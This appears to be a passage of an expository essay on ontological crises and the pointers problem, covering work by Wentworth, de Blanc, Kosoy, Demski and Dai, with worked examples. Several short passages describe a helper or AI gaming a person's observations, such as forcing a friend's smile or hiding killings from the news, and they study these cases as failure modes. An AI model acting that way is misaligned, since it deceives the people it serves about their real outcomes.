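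Designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The function must therefore contain a specification, such as Smith's name, address and photograph, which the agent later matches to some structure in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning until it finds a match, if it ever does. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work there, though not in every conceivable environment. He also doesn't accept that using rewards avoids the need for such knowledge, because designers must know a good deal about an environment to be sure that its rewards accurately indicate what the agent should do.

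### Utility over latent variables

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people's values have a similar structure. His simplified person has a causal model, which describes how a set of variables X affect one another, and chooses the action a that maximizes

E[u(X) | do(A = a)],

the expected utility if the person sets the action A to a. Most of the variables are latent, meaning that the person infers them and never observes them directly. Eyes register light and ears register vibrations, but people have to infer trees, cars and each other's moods. Since people care more about trees and moods than about patterns of light, the inputs to u are mostly latent.

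The person therefore has only an estimate of u, which may differ from its true value. Suppose u is 1 if a friend is happy and 0 otherwise, and the person thinks both equally likely. The friend smiles with probability 0.9 when happy and 0.3 when unhappy. If the person sees a smile, the estimate of u rises to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75,

and if there is no smile, it falls to 0.125. Now a helper can secretly do one of two things: make the friend smile whatever the friend feels, or improve the friend's life, which raises the chance of happiness to 0.6.

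| Helper's act | Chance that the friend is happy | Person's average estimate afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Force a smile | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Improve the friend's life | 0.6 | 0.54 |

A helper who maximizes the person's later estimates will force the smile. A person who heard both acts described in advance would choose the improvement, since a forced smile is no evidence of happiness. Wentworth gives another example, in which an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low if she sees mass graves in the news, but she misses killings that the pictures don't show. The AI concludes that she wants killings kept out of the news.

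Some commenters doubted that people care about anything beyond their estimates. One argued that we want our friends to be really happy only because a pretence would probably break down later. This argument doesn't explain Wentworth's example of paying someone to etch our names on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If the engraver left our names off, we might never find out, yet many customers would pay more for an honest engraver than for one who would send them a fake photograph.

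One can, however, describe the same choices without mentioning what the customer cares about behind the observations. Let o be what an agent observes after performing act a, and define

u*(o, a) = Σ P(x | o, do(a)) u(x),

summing over the values x of the latent variables. Maximizing the expected value of u* leads to exactly the same choices as maximizing that of u. In the example of the friend, a smile that the person has done nothing to cause is worth 0.75, and one that the person has forced is worth 0.5. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether an agent cares about latent variables or about its observations and actions. Hibbard's u(h) also depends on both observations and actions. That is why his result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's, which concerns utility functions of observations alone.

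The disadvantage of u* is that it mixes the agent's wants with its beliefs. If the person comes to think that the friend, out of politeness, smiles with probability 0.9 even when unhappy, the value of a smile under u* falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The function u doesn't change, because the person still wants the same thing for the friend.

### Utilities that nobody computes

A utility function over latent variables can have far more inputs than an agent could ever evaluate. A computer program can store a rule for generating an infinite list and work out only the entries that somebody asks for. Wentworth thinks people's models of the world work in this way, and that their utility functions do too. If

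u(X) = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

and a decision affects only X₃, all the other terms cancel and the agent need only compare values of f₃. A woman in London can thus value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about him, because almost nothing she does affects him in a way she could predict. A short rule can also imply a ranking of more microstates than anyone could examine one by one.

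This works because the function is a sum. If she cared only about the happiness of the least happy person, the value of helping one person would depend on whether anyone else was worse off, so she would have to think about the others.

The same cancellation hides her values from an observer. If none of her acts affects the stranger, she will make the same choices whether his happiness has a large weight in her utility function, no weight or a negative one. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested looking at what people give to charity, how they vote and how hard they look for ways to help. But a gift doesn't show which description of it the giver cares about, just as buying almonds doesn't show whether someone wants nuts, protein or something to eat while driving. If she could give a dollar to any one of n people and picks the third, her choice shows whom she ranks first but not how she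 ranks the rest. Another commenter thought people give so little that their professed concern for strangers must be a delusion. Small gifts may be evidence of a small weight, or of doubts about what gifts achieve, but they can't establish that people the giver can't affect have no weight.

A hypothetical offer would be better evidence. She can do nothing for a prisoner in a distant country, but she would understand an offer to free him for a dollar, and someone could conceivably make it. Her case therefore differs from that of the traveller who must rank arriving on a cancelled flight. So even on the behavioural reading of preference, she can have a definite preference about someone she will never meet. However, nobody could make her such an offer about people who died before she was born.

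Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates several problems that readers of Wentworth's post had treated as one. People can't evaluate the whole world, so it is hard to say what a more accurate evaluation by their own values would be. It is also hard to infer their values from what they do, because someone who wants a thing and plans well makes the same choices as someone who wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that even a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this. But Demski thinks Wentworth was mainly describing ontology mismatch, which would remain even if we knew a person's utility function exactly.

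### Categories that physics does not settle

A short entry on the forum LessWrong, *the pointers problem*, describes the task as finding a function f that takes a chair in an agent's model to a chair in the real world. No such function exists if physics doesn't settle what counts as a chair. A more general link is a probability q(x | ω), the weight that the agent gives to category x when the physical state is ω. If v(x) is the utility of category x, and L(ω) is the probability that lottery L gives to state ω, then

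EU(L) = Σ L(ω) × [Σ q(x | ω) v(x)],

with the outer sum over states and the inner one over categories. When a coarse-graining exists, q is always 0 or 1.

Suppose physical state a is clearly good, state c is clearly not good, and state b is borderline. If "good" has a utility of 1 and "not good" a utility of 0, an even chance of a or c is worth 0.5, while b for certain is worth q(good | b). An agent for whom q(good | b) is 0.7 prefers b, and an agent for whom it is 0.3 prefers the gamble. The two agents can therefore rank the same two lotteries in opposite orders even if they agree about all of physics and about the utilities of "good" and "not good".

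Physics can't settle which agent is right, because both already have a complete description of b. The axioms of expected utility can't settle it either, because both sets of preferences satisfy them. The first agent gives the three states utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the second gives them 1, 0.3 and 0.

If someone could offer b, an agent's choices would reveal its number, since the first agent is indifferent between b and a 0.7 chance of a with c otherwise. But the agent might be unsure whether b is good, or might regard b as a third category that is worth 0.7. It would pay for information only if it were unsure. Imagine a test that reveals whether b is good before the agent chooses between b and the even gamble. It would take b after a positive result and the gamble after a negative one, so the test would raise its expected utility from 0.7 to

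0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

An agent that thinks there is nothing more to find out about b would pay nothing for the test.

In a review of Wentworth's post, Kosoy proposed a model in which the link can come from the agent's initial beliefs. The agent starts with a simple description of the world and assigns a reward to each state in it. Each detailed hypothesis about the world comes with an interpretation map, which matches every detailed state to a simple one and gives it the same reward. Two hypotheses might share the same physics and differ only in whether the map counts b as good. If their initial probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the link is 0.7. No observation can favour one over the other, so the agent never revises the ratio. Kosoy left open what an agent could be sure of achieving when its observations can't distinguish between its hypotheses.

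The link matters little if borderline states are rare, as they are for an animal choosing between a meal and nothing. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and borderline states have a total probability of at most δ, the error bound for coarse outcomes limits the link's effect on expected utility to δ. A 0.8 chance of a clearly good state then beats a 0.5 chance under any link if δ is below 0.3.

Other categories are less clear-cut. Demski's example is depression, which people speak of as a single latent variable that causes the symptoms. Many psychologists think instead that the symptoms reinforce one another, with no underlying cause. Linking five variables directly to one another takes ten links, while linking each to one hidden variable takes five, so a mind may use the hidden variable because it makes the model simpler, and then come to care about it. If someone wants to be free of depression,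 and the most accurate model contains only symptoms, physics and psychology won't determine which combinations of symptoms count as depression. Demski warns that a helper whose model lacks the variable must not settle for convincing people that they are cured.

### Categories with nothing in them

Wentworth also considers someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, q(happy ghosts | ω) is 0 for every state ω, so no lottery over microstates gives any chance of that outcome. The believer's preferences can still be coherent. Suppose happy ghosts have a utility of 1 for her, lighting incense has a utility of −0.1 in itself, and she thinks lighting it raises the probability that ghosts are happy from 0.3 to 0.6. She values lighting it at 0.5 and not lighting it at 0.3. A calculation over the microstates that can occur gives −0.1 and 0, which reverses her ranking.

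Several commenters saw no difficulty in this. One pointed out that a person can want ghosts to be happy if they exist, while believing that they don't. Another thought that the worst result would be some wasted effort. Demski agrees that the case is harmless as it stands, and makes it harder in stages. First he supposes that the happiness of her ancestors' ghosts is central to her morality, and that she explains honesty, diligence and not murdering her relatives by it. Even this causes no trouble if her beliefs and values already determine how she would judge a world without ghosts. He therefore adds that she wouldn't know what to do with herself if she learned the truth, and that she doesn't trust the reaction she would have. He describes three possible reactions:

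- She gives up the explanations and keeps her other values as nearly intact as she can, so she still thinks lying is bad.
- She gives up everything that she had explained by ghosts, which leaves physical pleasure, beauty and dancing that isn't ceremonial.
- She keeps some of these values and drops others, perhaps by asking what she would have come to value anyway and where the belief in ghosts had distorted her judgment.

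If honesty was worth 10 to her because it pleased her ancestors, its value without ghosts is 10 after the first reaction, 0 after the second, and might be anything in between after the third. The three resulting utility functions can agree about every world that contains ghosts, so the choices she made while certain that ghosts exist aren't evidence for one function over the others. Demski thinks she needs philosophical help to decide how to change her mind.

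One commenter replied that few of a person's motives depend on ghosts. She protects her family for many reasons, and most of them would remain if she learned that ghosts don't exist. Another suggested that if there are no ghosts, something else must explain why she burns incense, such as conformity or liking the smell, and that this might be part of what she values. Both are plausible accounts of what most people would do, but they don't settle Demski's hardest case, in which the person doubts that what she would do is right.

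### Betting on what nobody can check

Wentworth says he came to the problem by reading economists on why firms exist and how they are organized. He concluded that incentives are hard to set when nobody can tell what happened, even in hindsight. He writes that the same difficulty applies to bets, and that some latent variables may not correspond to anything observable even in principle.

This is a good objection to using a latent variable as the event that decides who gets paid, but a latent variable can still be the prize. A customer who hires an engraver is gambling on whether her name will be on the plaque, and she can prefer a 0.9 chance that it will be to a 0.6 chance without ever learning the result. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms nor Savage's require an agent to find out which outcome it got. Her choice of engraver is evidence of what she wants only when combined with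 her beliefs about how honest the engravers are.

Where the latent variable is the event, people can bet on a proxy that they will be able to observe later. Suppose the person in the earlier example would pay at most 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if the friend smiles. If the friend smiles with probability 0.9 when happy and 0.3 when unhappy, the person's probability of happiness must be

(0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5.

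But the 0.9 and the 0.3 are also beliefs about happiness, and we cannot infer them from bets on smiles alone. If they were 0.8 and 0.2, the same price would imply a probability of two thirds.

Bets on several proxies reveal more than bets on one. Take a smile, a cheerful diary entry and a good appetite, and suppose that each is independent of the others once we know whether the friend is happy. There are then seven unknowns, namely the probability that the friend is happy and, for each proxy, its probability if the friend is happy and its probability if not. The proxies have eight possible combinations, and bets on these reveal seven independent probabilities. That is generally enough to determine all the unknowns, apart from which of the two hidden states to call "happy". With five proxies, there are 31 independent probabilities and only 11 unknowns, so most sets of prices would be inconsistent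 with a single two-valued hidden variable. Bets on observable things can thus reveal much more about latent variables than Wentworth's remark suggests, but they can't show that the hidden variable is happiness and not, for example, a wish to seem happy.

Proxy bets also create the same temptation as the delusion box, because anyone who holds a ticket on a smile gains by forcing one.

Whether a proxy can help depends on why nobody can check. Wentworth's example is someone who went missing ten years ago and may be living happily. That person might still come home, and a witness could inspect the plaque before the launch. More evidence can't settle a bet on whether the borderline state b is good, because everyone already has a complete description of it. The bettors could appoint a judge, but they would then be betting on the judge's opinion. A believer in ghosts and a sceptic who both expect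 the floorboards to creak on one night in five will accept the same bets about creaking, though only the believer thinks ghosts cause it.

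## Carrying a utility function from one description of the world to another

An agent that replaces its whole picture of the world, rather than dropping a single belief, may find that its utility function no longer applies to anything in the new one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movements of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, or don't appear at all, it can no longer work out how well it is doing.

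An agent like AIXI never has this problem, because its possible inputs stay the same whatever it believes causes them. But de Blanc wanted a utility function about the environment itself, not about a signal that the agent might manipulate.

### Fitting one model to another

De Blanc's method covers models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities given by a matrix Tˣ, which has one column for each starting state. The new state determines the probability of each sensor reading, and a matrix A holds these probabilities for every state. The old model has the matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁.

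The old utility function u₀ gives a number to each old state. To extend it, de Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state j, a probability φᵢⱼ to each old state i. The utility of a new state is then

u₁(j) = Σ φᵢⱼ u₀(i),

summing over the old states. This φ is a link of the same kind as q(x | ω) in the last section. There the link came from the agent's own view of what counts as good, whereas de Blanc calculates it from the structure of the two models.

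He also needs a map ψ in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other. To predict what action x does in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model with φ, apply T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with ψ. If the maps are good, ψT₀ˣφ is close to T₁ˣ. Likewise, φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ, A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ should be close to A₀.

De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same possibilities, it is

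D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ),

measured in bits. It is zero if p and q are the same, and infinite if q rules out something that has a positive probability under p. He takes each column of a model's own matrices as p and the corresponding translated column as q. He then adds up the divergences of all the columns and searches for the φ and ψ that make the total as small as possible.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, stays put if it walks into an end wall, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It gets a utility of 1 for standing at the right end and 0 anywhere else. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran his search ten times from random starting points, and the best φ was as follows:

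| Old cell | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were (0, 0, 0, 1), so the new ones are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should go to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The simulation behind this answer is rough. A step right from new cell 2 leads to new cell 3. The translation maps new cell 2 to old cell 2, from which the step leads to old cell 3. ψ then sends old cell 3 to new cell 3 with a probability of only 0.283 and to new cell 4 with a probability of 0.715. The divergence for this column is log₂(1/0.283), or about 1.8 bits. No exact translation was available. If ψ sent each of the four old cells to a single new cell, it would miss at least one of the five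 new cells, and the divergence would be infinite for any step that leads to a missed cell.

The corridor is also an easy case, because the agent has a sensor reading that occurs only in its favourite cell. Suppose it had wanted to stand in old cell 2. The same φ gives the new cells utilities of (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), so the middle cell is worth about half. Old cell 2 was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, but in the new corridor those descriptions fit different cells, 2 and 3. An agent that had wanted to be one step from the left end should give the middle cell a utility of 0, and one that had wanted to be two steps from the right end should give it 1. The old utility function doesn't record which the agent wanted. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, observes that discussions of the subject typically use examples where it is moderately obvious how people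 would want to resolve the crisis.

De Blanc's criterion can also fail to distinguish two states that have different utilities. Imagine a lamp in a sealed room. The agent wants the lamp to be on. It can press a switch that turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on, or it can leave the switch alone, and no sensor shows the result. With the states in the order "on, off", the matrices are

T(leave) = [1 0; 0 1], T(press) = [0 1; 1 0], A = [1 1],

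where a semicolon starts a new row. Swapping "on" and "off" leaves all three unchanged. Now let the agent adopt a new model that describes the room by two electrical states, a and b, with the same three matrices. A map that takes a to "on" and b to "off" has a total divergence of zero, and so does a map that takes a to "off" and b to "on". If the agent is 90% sure that the room is in state a, it should leave the switch alone under one map and press it under the other.

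De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the models and not on how anyone labels their states, so a better search wouldn't break the tie. Matching the agent's beliefs as well would help. If the agent saw the lamp burning before someone sealed the room, and was 90% sure that it was still on, then a would correspond to "on". If the agent thought both states equally likely, the tie would remain, but pressing the switch and leaving it alone would have the same expected utility under either map.

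De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He left open what to do about continuous models, time steps of different lengths and new sensors. He also assumed the two models would be nearly alike, since both resemble the same reality. That is reasonable for corridors of four and five cells, but much less so for an animal's model of food and a physicist's model of particles, which may resemble reality in different respects.

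### When another agent must have the same concept

Wentworth later looked for conditions under which a translation is guaranteed to exist. In Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. The paper gives two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
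- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both the mediation and redundancy conditions is a natural latent. Both conditions can hold approximately. The mediation error, ε_med, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution and one in which X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the entropy of Λ given X₁ or given X₂, whichever is larger. This is the average number of bits still needed to specify Λ for someone who knows only the part that is less informative about it.

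Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Once the bias is known, neither batch helps predict the other, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because each batch reveals the bias to within about 0.03. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent. Whether most flips in the first batch came up heads is also redundant, because Carol can nearly always tell it from the second batch. But it isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. Even once it is known, more heads in one batch still indicate more heads in the other.

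Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, it determines every redundant variable. Suppose it didn't, and that for some value of Bob's latent Alice's variable could be either "yes" or "no", with equal probability. Alice can read her variable off X₁ or off X₂, and the two readings always agree. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so the readings would have to disagree half the time. With errors, the bound is

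H(Alice's variable | Bob's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H is entropy in bits, ε_med is the error for Bob's latent and ε_red is the error for Alice's variable. Suppose Alice's variable is whether Carol's first batch came up mostly heads, and Bob's latent is the bias. Then ε_med is 0 and ε_red is 0.058 bits if all biases are equally likely beforehand, so Bob's latent determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. His best guess about a variable is wrong with a probability of at most half its entropy in bits, or 0.06 here. If Alice assigns a utility of 1 to "mostly heads" and 0 to anything else, Bob will on average misjudge her utility by no more than 0.06.

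Redundancy is also necessary for a guarantee that holds whatever latent Bob uses. He could use X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, or he could use X₂. A variable that is a function of his latent in both cases must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so a utility function over one can be converted by substitution into a utility function over the other.

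The theorem covers de Blanc's opening example better than his own method does. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known. So temperature should be approximately a natural latent. If a quantum model makes the same predictions about two chunks of the gas, and explains all the connections between them, then temperature must be approximately a function of the model's own latent variables. The agent that wanted to maintain a temperature can still do so with the new model, and an animal's preference for warmth should carry over in the same way.

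Many other things that agents value don't qualify so easily. The friend in the last section smiles with probability 0.9 when happy and 0.3 when unhappy. If both moods are equally likely, someone who has seen whether the friend is smiling still has 0.70 bits of uncertainty about the mood on average. With a second sign of the same quality, ε_red would still be 0.70 and the bound would be 1.4 bits. The mood contains only 1 bit, so this bound guarantees nothing. Grouping more evidence into each part, as Wentworth and Lorell recommend for dice, would tighten the bound. If the friend's mood lasted for a month, for example, the smiles from either fortnight would nearly determine it.

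The sealed lamp fails completely, because nothing the agent observes contains any trace of it. Borderline cases fail too, because two agents who draw the line around "good" in different places can't find each other's line by inspecting more of the world. The theorem also doesn't apply to a psychologist who thinks the symptoms of depression cause one another and whose model has no latent variable that makes the symptoms independent.

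Some categories that aren't natural latents can still be carried over because they are functions of natural latents. Food is an example. Whether a leaf feeds an animal depends on the species of both, and one can identify either species from almost any piece of the organism. An agent with other concepts will therefore probably have variables that determine whether a leaf is food for a koala, even if the agent has no word for food.

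Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions only about X₁ and X₂. But an agent usually changes its model because the old one made a wrong prediction. De Blanc's two corridors differ in how many steps it takes to walk from one end to the other, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a variable that depends on such walks.

### Leaving the utility function where it is

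Kosoy proposed to Demski that the utility function stay in one macroscopic ontology, so that it would never need translating. De Blanc's agent would then always assign utility to temperatures. Learning about atoms, and later about quantum states, would change only its predictions of what happens to the temperature when someone opens a window.

Demski worried that such an agent would be too cautious. Its macroscopic ontology doesn't specify microscopic details or even assign them probabilities, which is called Knightian uncertainty. If the agent prepares for the worst case, it might fear that any unusual experiment could destroy the world. Kosoy replied that the agent isn't completely uncertain about these details, because its beliefs are made up of finer hypotheses that each specify some of them.

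Each finer hypothesis still needs a map from its physical states to the macroscopic ones, like the interpretation maps that Kosoy proposed in her review of Wentworth's post. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, find a fault in such maps. Suppose an agent values paperclips and, like AIXI, gives a hypothesis of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Someone proposes that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, will double if all paperclips are red. This should be an extremely complicated law, because physics has no simple term for a paperclip. If it takes 1,000 bits to define one in terms of particles, the law has a weight of less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ compared with ordinary physics. But a hypothesis with a map from particles to paperclips already includes that definition, so adding the law may take only another 20 bits, which raises its relative weight to about one in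 a million.

Kosoy and Appel's alternative dates from late 2021, according to the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). They propose that value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the physical states themselves. Using such a utility function requires a way to determine which computations the world runs.

An agent starts with a finite list of programs. A computational universe, γ, assigns an output to every program on the list. Only one assignment is correct, but the agent doesn't know which because it can't run every program. Each of its hypotheses includes its own set of physical states, which might be arrangements of particles or fields, and a joint belief about physical states and computational universes. A function called the bridge transform converts this joint belief into a belief about which programs the physical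 world runs.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism identifies which computations the physical world runs by finding sets of computational universes that are compatible with that world. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, illustrates such a set, α, with the multiplication 7 × 9. If the answer is 63 in every member of α, the world runs the computation. If the answer is 16 in one member and 42 in another, nothing in the physical world depends on it. In that case, nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out mentally or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

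The world may depend only partly on a program's output. Suppose a bell rings with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.3 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for ringing and 0.1 for silence, so there could be a total probability of 0.4 that the world behaves the same way whatever the output is. The bridge transform then allows a probability of at most 0.4 that the world doesn't run the program.

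The theory uses infra-Bayesian beliefs, which are roughly sets of probability distributions. If an agent had a single distribution over computations and physics, the bridge transform would imply, more or less, that the world always runs every program. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected loss across the set, where loss is negative utility.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the agent drops the physical states once it knows which programs the world may be running. Its loss function depends only on γ and α, which have the same form whether the hypothesis was about particles or fields, so the agent doesn't have to redefine its losses when it replaces one hypothesis with the other. The physical states connect the programs to the rest of the world, since the two hypotheses can disagree about which programs run. Ogren adds that all such agents have loss functions over the same domain,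 so it is easy to define when two of them want the same thing, even if their sensors differ.

For an agent that values diamonds, Kosoy and Appel first choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition. The theory could be classical physics, with diamond defined by its hardness and other properties, or nonrelativistic quantum mechanics, with diamond defined by its molecular structure. The two definitions might apply to the same stones in our universe but to different ones in another, and they think neither choice is uniquely right. A history that contains diamonds is real if the world runs the computation that simulates that history under the chosen theory. Kosoy and Appel think most human values work similarly, with a theory of people and social life in place of the theory of physics.

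This only moves the translation problem. If an animal has a theory of food, real meals fit it only roughly. Kosoy and Appel can handle a theory that leaves some things unspecified, but they had not worked out how to handle one that involves chance. If a theory is slightly false, the world doesn't exactly run its computations. Whether there is a meal then depends on a standard of approximation, and different standards may lead to different answers in borderline cases.

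There may also be no objective fact about which computations the world runs. If a hypothesis assumes that a program outputs 1, the bridge transform counts that output as a fact present in the physical world, so the result seems to depend on what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the physical world, so when it learns the hypothesis, its memory comes to contain the output. Another agent that knows this should agree that the fact is physically present. They leave open how far that agreement extends.

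### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that the world runs a program but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel designed it this way because an agent that looks more closely at the world may discover small processes it had missed, and these may run further programs. An agent that switches from describing the world as everyday objects to describing it as atoms can therefore add computations without contradicting what it already knew.

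Combined with worst-case reasoning, this means that an agent can act on a wish for a computation to run, but not on a wish for it not to run. Suppose an agent has a loss of 10 if the world runs a certain simulation of suffering and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can switch off the only computer known to run it. But its beliefs don't rule out that some unnoticed process runs the simulation elsewhere, so the worst expected loss is 10 whatever it does, and it has no reason to switch the computer off. Now suppose that the computer runs a simulation of happiness, and the agent has a loss of 0 if the world runs that simulation and 10 if it doesn't. Leaving the computer on guarantees a loss of 0, while switching it off risks a loss of 10, so the agent will leave it on.

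Kosoy and Appel therefore require that the loss never increase when more computations run, which they call the monotonicity principle. The principle makes death the worst possible outcome for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, because the world stops running the agent's program. In their construction, an agent with several copies has the loss of the copy that is best off, so making another copy never increases the loss. For an agent that cares about other people, the death of everyone it cares about is at least as bad as any life they could have.

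Most people have preferences that contradict this. They can imagine worlds so full of suffering that it would be better if nobody lived in them. Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, which they list roughly in order of plausibility:

1. Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but human beings aren't perfect physicalists and had no evolutionary need to be.
2. Something is wrong with the theory.
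3. An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so it gives some probability to an afterlife. Someone who prefers death to a terrible life may simply have a strong prior expectation of surviving it.
4. The principle is correct, and people should accept its consequences.

The afterlife response seems weak as an account of human preferences. Someone who is sure that death is the end may still prefer it to a terrible life. A theory that attributes to her a hidden expectation of survival describes her choices by changing her beliefs, which Baccelli's algebra showed is always possible. The appeal to perfect physicalists may be correct, but it leaves out the agents whose values the theory was meant to carry over. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still regarded its conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection, and every solution she knew required accepting something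 strange. She nevertheless thought the theory was the best available account of how an agent could reason about a world that includes itself.

The harm might be limited in practice. Kosoy and Appel point out that an agent that wrongly obeyed the principle would err mainly when choosing between the destruction of everything and something even worse, and that if these were the only options, things must already have gone terribly wrong.

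Ogren changes the theory itself. His "conservative" bridge transform keeps only those possibilities in which the world runs no more computations than the hypothesis requires, then adjusts the result so that it is still a consistent belief. The agent no longer assumes that the simulation of suffering may be running unnoticed, so it has a reason to switch off the computer. Kosoy and Appel had considered a simple repair of this kind, but expected it to interfere with learning, because a more detailed hypothesis would no longer always narrow the agent's uncertainty. The conflict seems real, because an agent that takes the absence of a computation for granted may learn from a finer description that the computation was running all along, and must then revise its estimate of how bad the world is. People do revise such estimates, for example when they discover that an animal can feel pain after all.

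### Ontological crises in people

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, people and pets, and its utility function takes a list of these, with their shapes and colours, as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The new model doesn't supply such a list, so the utility function crashes.

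Dai suggests that people are in a position like the robot's. Their everyday models divide the world into oneself, other people and "dumb matter". An amount of pain is something like a label attached to a person, and selfishness only requires treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. A model made of particles has no such labels, so to be selfish, an agent would need a detailed description of which particles make up itself.

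People can still act on their values after learning physics because they never really replace their old model of the world. They keep that model and their values, and add rules for when to consult physics. One commenter remarked that knowing apples are made of atoms had never stopped him from eating them. Dai thinks this approach is clever, since it lets people use physics without deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. He doubts that it would still work if people had many copies of themselves or merged into group minds. Some hard cases already exist, such as deciding when a fetus becomes capable of feeling pain.

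Loss of religious faith is a common example of an ontological crisis, and LessWrong's reference entry *Ontological Crisis* uses it to explain the term. Dai disagrees, arguing that a world of selves, other people and matter is just a world of gods, selves, other people and matter with zero gods, so most of a former believer's utility function still applies. A commenter objected that some believers may put pleasing God above everything else, so losing their faith would leave them with only the considerations that used to be tie-breakers. One reply was that few believers act as if they had such preferences, since they often break what they take to be God's commands.

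Another commenter argued that preferences about everyday things do concern the real world, because the world causes a person to form a mental model and the person then judges what is in the model. Joining these steps gives a function from physical states to values. This is a utility function over microstates, but not the right one. If somebody tampers with the person's senses so that the model wrongly contains a happy friend, the function assigns the same value as if the friend were happy, which is the delusion box problem again. One could use only models formed in normal conditions, but then somebody has to specify which conditions are normal.

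Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no good translation exists. People's models of the world evolved haphazardly, and people dislike moral choices that seem arbitrary. If every translation of their values into physics were arbitrary, nihilism might be a reasonable response. A commenter replied that the problem is too many translations. A translation of the robot's goal only has to make the robot collect change in the kind of house it was built for, and countless translations do that but differ on everything else. Someone choosing among them would still need a reason to prefer one.

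Demski thinks the reason has to come from the agent. In an exchange with Wentworth about the pointers problem, he argued that nobody should impose a method of translation from outside, because an agent can have preferences about how to reinterpret its values. The agent must also trust the new model. If a helper believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the agent doesn't, the helper may make plans that the agent has good reason to reject, even if the two have the same utility function. Demski would therefore have the helper use the agent's prior beliefs along with its utility function. If the helper's evidence ought to convince the agent, updating the agent's prior on that evidence will lead to the new model anyway. For a person, he means the prior that the person would endorse on reflection, since people's actual beliefs are often badly mistaken.

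Wentworth agrees that some cases need this kind of reflection, but he expects them to be rare. He thinks a general method for matching concepts between models probably exists, and that it could report an error when no match is possible instead of returning a wrong answer. Natural latents are a step towards such a method. With it, a person's wish for a warm room would carry over automatically, and the person would only need to reflect on cases without a match, such as the happiness of ghosts.

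The agent that wanted to stand in the second cell of the corridor may belong to either group. If it remembers that it liked being next to the left-hand wall, the middle cell of the longer corridor is worth nothing to it, whatever de Blanc's criterion implies. If it never had a reason for its preference, it has to decide now what the middle cell is worth, and one half is only one possible answer.
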